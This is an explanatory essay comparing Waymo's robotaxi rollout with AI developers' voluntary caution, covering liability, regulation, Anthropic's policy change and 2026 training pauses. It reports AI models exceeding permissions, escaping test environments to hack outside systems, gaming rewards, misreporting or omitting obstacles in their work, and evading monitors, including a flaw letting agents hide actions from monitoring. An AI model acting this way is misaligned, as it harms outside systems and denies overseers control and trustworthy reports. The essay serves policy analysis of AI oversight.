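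Eleven incidents without a crash are also too few to be reassuring. If each entry into a closed lane had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a collision, and the incidents were independent, the chance of no collision in 11 entries would be

0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

Waymo would therefore have had nearly a one-in-three chance of avoiding a crash even if the practice were that dangerous. Several cars entered the same closures, so the incidents were not fully independent and are even weaker evidence of safety.

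An overall crash rate can also hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some large number of miles, and Waymo has 18 over the same distance on ordinary roads, which is 82 percent fewer. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 is in a closed lane, where Waymo's crash rate is 50 times the human average, or 5,000 on the same scale. Its overall rate would be

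0.9999 × 18 + 0.0001 × 5,000 ≈ 18.5

Waymo could still claim about 81 or 82 percent fewer injury crashes. The figures for closed lanes are invented, but the calculation shows why a good average is weak evidence of how a car behaves around a road crew.

Most of Waymo's 270 million miles were probably on surface streets. The total runs through June 2026, when the company had offered the public freeway rides for only about six months. It also leaves out the failures that led to the ban.

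It also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. The school-bus fault, for example, appeared with the August 2025 release, so the tens of millions of miles Waymo had driven before then could not have revealed it.

Because Waymo's cars share software, they can also make the same mistake at the same place. When one human driver misreads a lane closure, most others usually read it correctly, but three Waymos drove into the closure near Burlingame and seven entered closed lanes on May 18. Shared software makes repairs easier, but until Waymo has a working update, each additional car it sends onto the freeway adds to the risk for the people working there.

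## Whether AI developers would be cautious without outside approval

Companies that develop general AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are in much the same legal position as Waymo when it arrived in Arizona. Their models can write software, browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the companies can usually release a new one without first asking a government for permission. If Waymo's caution came largely from inside the company, AI developers might be cautious without permits too. Whether they would be depends on why Waymo was cautious and whether AI developers have the same reasons.

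OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, uses aviation and nuclear power as models. Any lesson about AI developers from robotaxis is an inference, and a weaker one than the inference drawn from comparing Waymo with Cruise.

### Which of Waymo's reasons apply

An AI agent, a model that acts on a computer without step-by-step instructions, can do damage that nobody notices, whereas witnesses can see whose car it is when a Waymo drives past a stopped school bus. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. By late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had told more than 100 organizations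 about unauthorized activity by its agents, and some of those organizations presumably had not known about it.

Robotaxi companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. But according to TechRadar, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is when a model behaves in ways that go against its developers' intentions.

Liability probably also puts less pressure on AI developers than on robotaxi companies, because an AI model often has a user who can be blamed, while a robotaxi has no driver. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the developer can argue that the criminal is responsible. That argument would be harder to make about the July breach, which happened in a developer's own tests. Fear of lawsuits may therefore make developers more careful about what their agents do unprompted than about what customers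 do with them, though this is an inference, not a prediction of how courts would rule.

Waymo can limit the harm from a mistake by restricting where and how far its cars drive. AI developers can restrict who uses a model. When OpenAI prepared to release a model called Astra, it planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers first, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Developers run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, and each run is another chance for the model to escape. If the chance is *p* per run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is

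1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an AI agent escaped in one run out of 10,000, 5,000 runs would have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one escape. A company could lower that chance by doing fewer runs, but that wouldn't limit the damage from a single escape. Unlike a car, which can hit only what is near it, an agent with internet access can reach systems anywhere.

Another difference is that Alphabet could pay for Waymo's slow rollout out of its profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending heavily and looking to raise money through stock market listings, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, told the publication that the companies "don't have huge moats", so they could lose customers to cheaper rivals. Among leading developers, Google's AI division does have a patient funder in Alphabet.

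The biggest difference between Waymo and AI developers may be the competition. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A two-week pause would use up about a tenth of that lead. A 241-day review, the time Waymo once waited for the CPUC, would last almost twice as long as the lead. Waymo let Cruise start charging for rides in San Francisco first and still came out ahead. An AI developer can't count on the same result, because its customers can switch to a rival's model without waiting for it to reach their city.

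Waymo also knew that California's DMV could take its cars off the road. US lawmakers are still proposing a similar power over AI in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Rep. Lieu's office has publicized, while Europe has gone further.

### What the law requires

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general AI models. It can demand information, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so its role is closer to NHTSA's than to the CPUC's.

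Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, but an audit is not permission to launch a product. When TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case program, for example, Waymo still decided which cities were ready.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so a company that signed it could ignore it without breaking the law.

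Other laws mainly require developers to produce documents. Anthropic (2026) cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples of governments starting to make developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These requirements resemble Arizona's self-certification rules.

None of these measures requires a developer to get an agency's approval before releasing a model, so a developer that delays a model in 2026 is not waiting for approval. The EU's powers could still make a developer careful before a release, since companies knew long in advance when enforcement would begin.

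### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability. That version, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards did not keep up with the models. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the change the policy's most significant update yet.

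No authority required the change. Anthropic attributed it partly to the difficulty of telling when a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory trials had finished.

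Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against model theft "currently not possible". It could not expect the government to require the strictest safeguards of its rivals either, given what it called an "anti-regulatory political climate".

The pledge may never have constrained Anthropic, because the company changed the policy before its models reached the levels at which it expected compliance to become hardest, and so before it found out how much it would have to give up. Waymo could not have changed the terms of a CPUC permit on its own, as Anthropic did with its policy.

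Anthropic says the old policy led it to build the filters it has used since May 2025 to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The new version commits Anthropic to publishing safety goals, grading its own progress, and issuing a risk report every three to six months. The company describes the goals as nonbinding. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, but those circumstances did not yet apply to Anthropic's models in February.

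The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken a pledge. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. But the pledge alone is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, because the company paused some of its work later that year.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, and both describe the steps as their own decisions.

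| When | Company | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training | Signs that a model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were outpacing its reviewers |
| Summer | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach and evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
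| Summer | Anthropic | Paused cybersecurity tests and some training | Its own models' breaches |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |

The April freeze is the best evidence of caution without a public failure to prompt it. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks it was using. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features.

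To test how much such faults matter, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on, then put it in simulations. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. If that result holds up, the freeze made Anthropic's models safer. But a model that cheats is also a worse product, and better security protects Anthropic's own secrets, so a company that cared only about profit might have taken some of the same steps.

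Anthropic paused some testing and training in the summer, after real harm had occurred. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside testing environment had internet access by mistake, although Claude had been told it had none. Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. It then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal tests, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

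Anthropic told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by August 31. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Waymo's internal review similarly missed the school-bus fault.

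OpenAI acted for similar reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability the company rates as Critical. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But by its own account, OpenAI paused some uses of its models immediately after the breach, which clearly prompted at least part of the response.

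The government does not seem to have ordered OpenAI to delay Astra. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In planning for such escapes, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that its monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

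The monitors caught it after 15 minutes. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI then took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert was highest-priority, OpenAI took about two hours longer than its own rule allowed.

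By September 25, OpenAI had also paused other work with its most capable models, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. The public learned of this on October 23. OpenAI decided for itself that its fix was good enough, as Waymo did when it returned to freeways in June.

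METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI safety, examined some of OpenAI's safeguards in a pilot review earlier in the year and reported in October that they had found several weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

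### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to Google's decision to drop its freeway system. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but in internal tests it sometimes exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This was a different model from the one that had reached the internet on September 20.

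OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1, a planned product, because of its own tests. No authority is known to have ordered this, and the model had not harmed any customer. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company with what seemed to be a unilateral decision. However, customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it may have lost little by waiting.

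OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, only seven weeks after news of the decision. The company's own tests found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. thezvi pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI evidently accepted some problems of the general kind that had helped stop GPT-6.1. As with Waymo's safety targets, outsiders can't tell exactly what standard the company applied.

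An earlier result shows why outside tests matter. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would attack the surrounding security systems when it faced a very hard task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, but Astra never did. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than the older model to carry out unauthorized attacks in its simulations, according to Mint. The tests differed, so both results could be right, but OpenAI's results alone would have given a more reassuring picture of Astra.

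### The case for voluntary caution

Companies can respond to new risks faster than most regulators. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the July breach, while the CPUC took 198 days to approve a passenger safety plan. Developers also know their systems best. If Anthropic's own scientists can't tell whether a model has reached a dangerous level, an agency with less access would struggle too and might refuse safe models or approve dangerous ones.

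One company's caution can also spread to others. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's disclosure of its breach similarly led Anthropic to find its own.

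A developer that fears losing staff, customers or its reputation has a selfish reason to be careful, as Waymo did after Uber's fatal crash. Waymo's record in Arizona shows that such reasons, together with unready technology, can keep a rollout slow for years.

### Why competition might defeat it

A simple calculation shows how a company might refuse to pause alone but support a rule that made everyone pause. Let *d* be the losses from accidents that the company expects a pause to prevent, *c* the direct cost of the pause, and *k* the business it would lose to rivals that kept going. If money is all that matters, the company should pause alone only if

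*d* > *c* + *k*

If the company's rivals have to pause too, *k* falls to zero, and pausing makes sense whenever *d* is greater than *c*. Suppose a pause prevents $50 million in losses, costs $20 million directly, and would send $100 million in business to rivals. The company would lose $70 million by pausing alone but gain $30 million if everyone paused. It could therefore sincerely ask for a binding rule while refusing to pause before its rivals do.

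Waymo's *k* was often small, because its rivals had few cars and had to enter each city separately. An AI developer's *k* should be much larger, because open-weight models are only about four months behind, and it grows with the length of the pause. The pauses of 2026 lasted days to weeks and mostly covered only part of a company's work. They are good evidence that developers will accept short delays, but no developer has yet shown that it would stop for a year while its rivals caught up. Anthropic dropped its pledge, which suggests that it didn't want to promise that it would.

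The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. A company pays for only part of the damage its models cause, especially when nobody can trace it, so *d* is smaller for the company than for society. So even a developer with no rivals might pause too little.

When caution is voluntary, safety also depends on the least careful company. Arizona's rules allowed both Waymo's safeguards and Uber's weaker ones. thezvi argues that Anthropic's "race to the top" also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

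### The companies' own calls for rules

Developers have asked for more than voluntary caution. Anthropic says that slowing the whole field, unlike slowing one company's work, requires coordination between government and industry. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has since proposed five minimum elements for AI legislation and opposed broad federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI says developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

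In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, adds that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some future models inside their laboratories. Anthropic had also delayed a stage of training to strengthen security. Neither company had announced a general halt.

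These calls may be partly self-interested. Von Thun thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but stresses that the companies also face cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese. A costly requirement could hurt those competitors more than it hurts OpenAI or Anthropic. Waymo's 2021 proposal on safety cases would also have suited Waymo. A rule that benefits its supporters can still be a good one, so it matters more who would check compliance. Jackson argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

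But an agency with power only over releases would miss much of the danger. The July breach and the September escape both happened during testing or training, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk. California's permits cover both testing and public service. A similar system for AI would have to cover some training and testing, which developers now do without outside approval.
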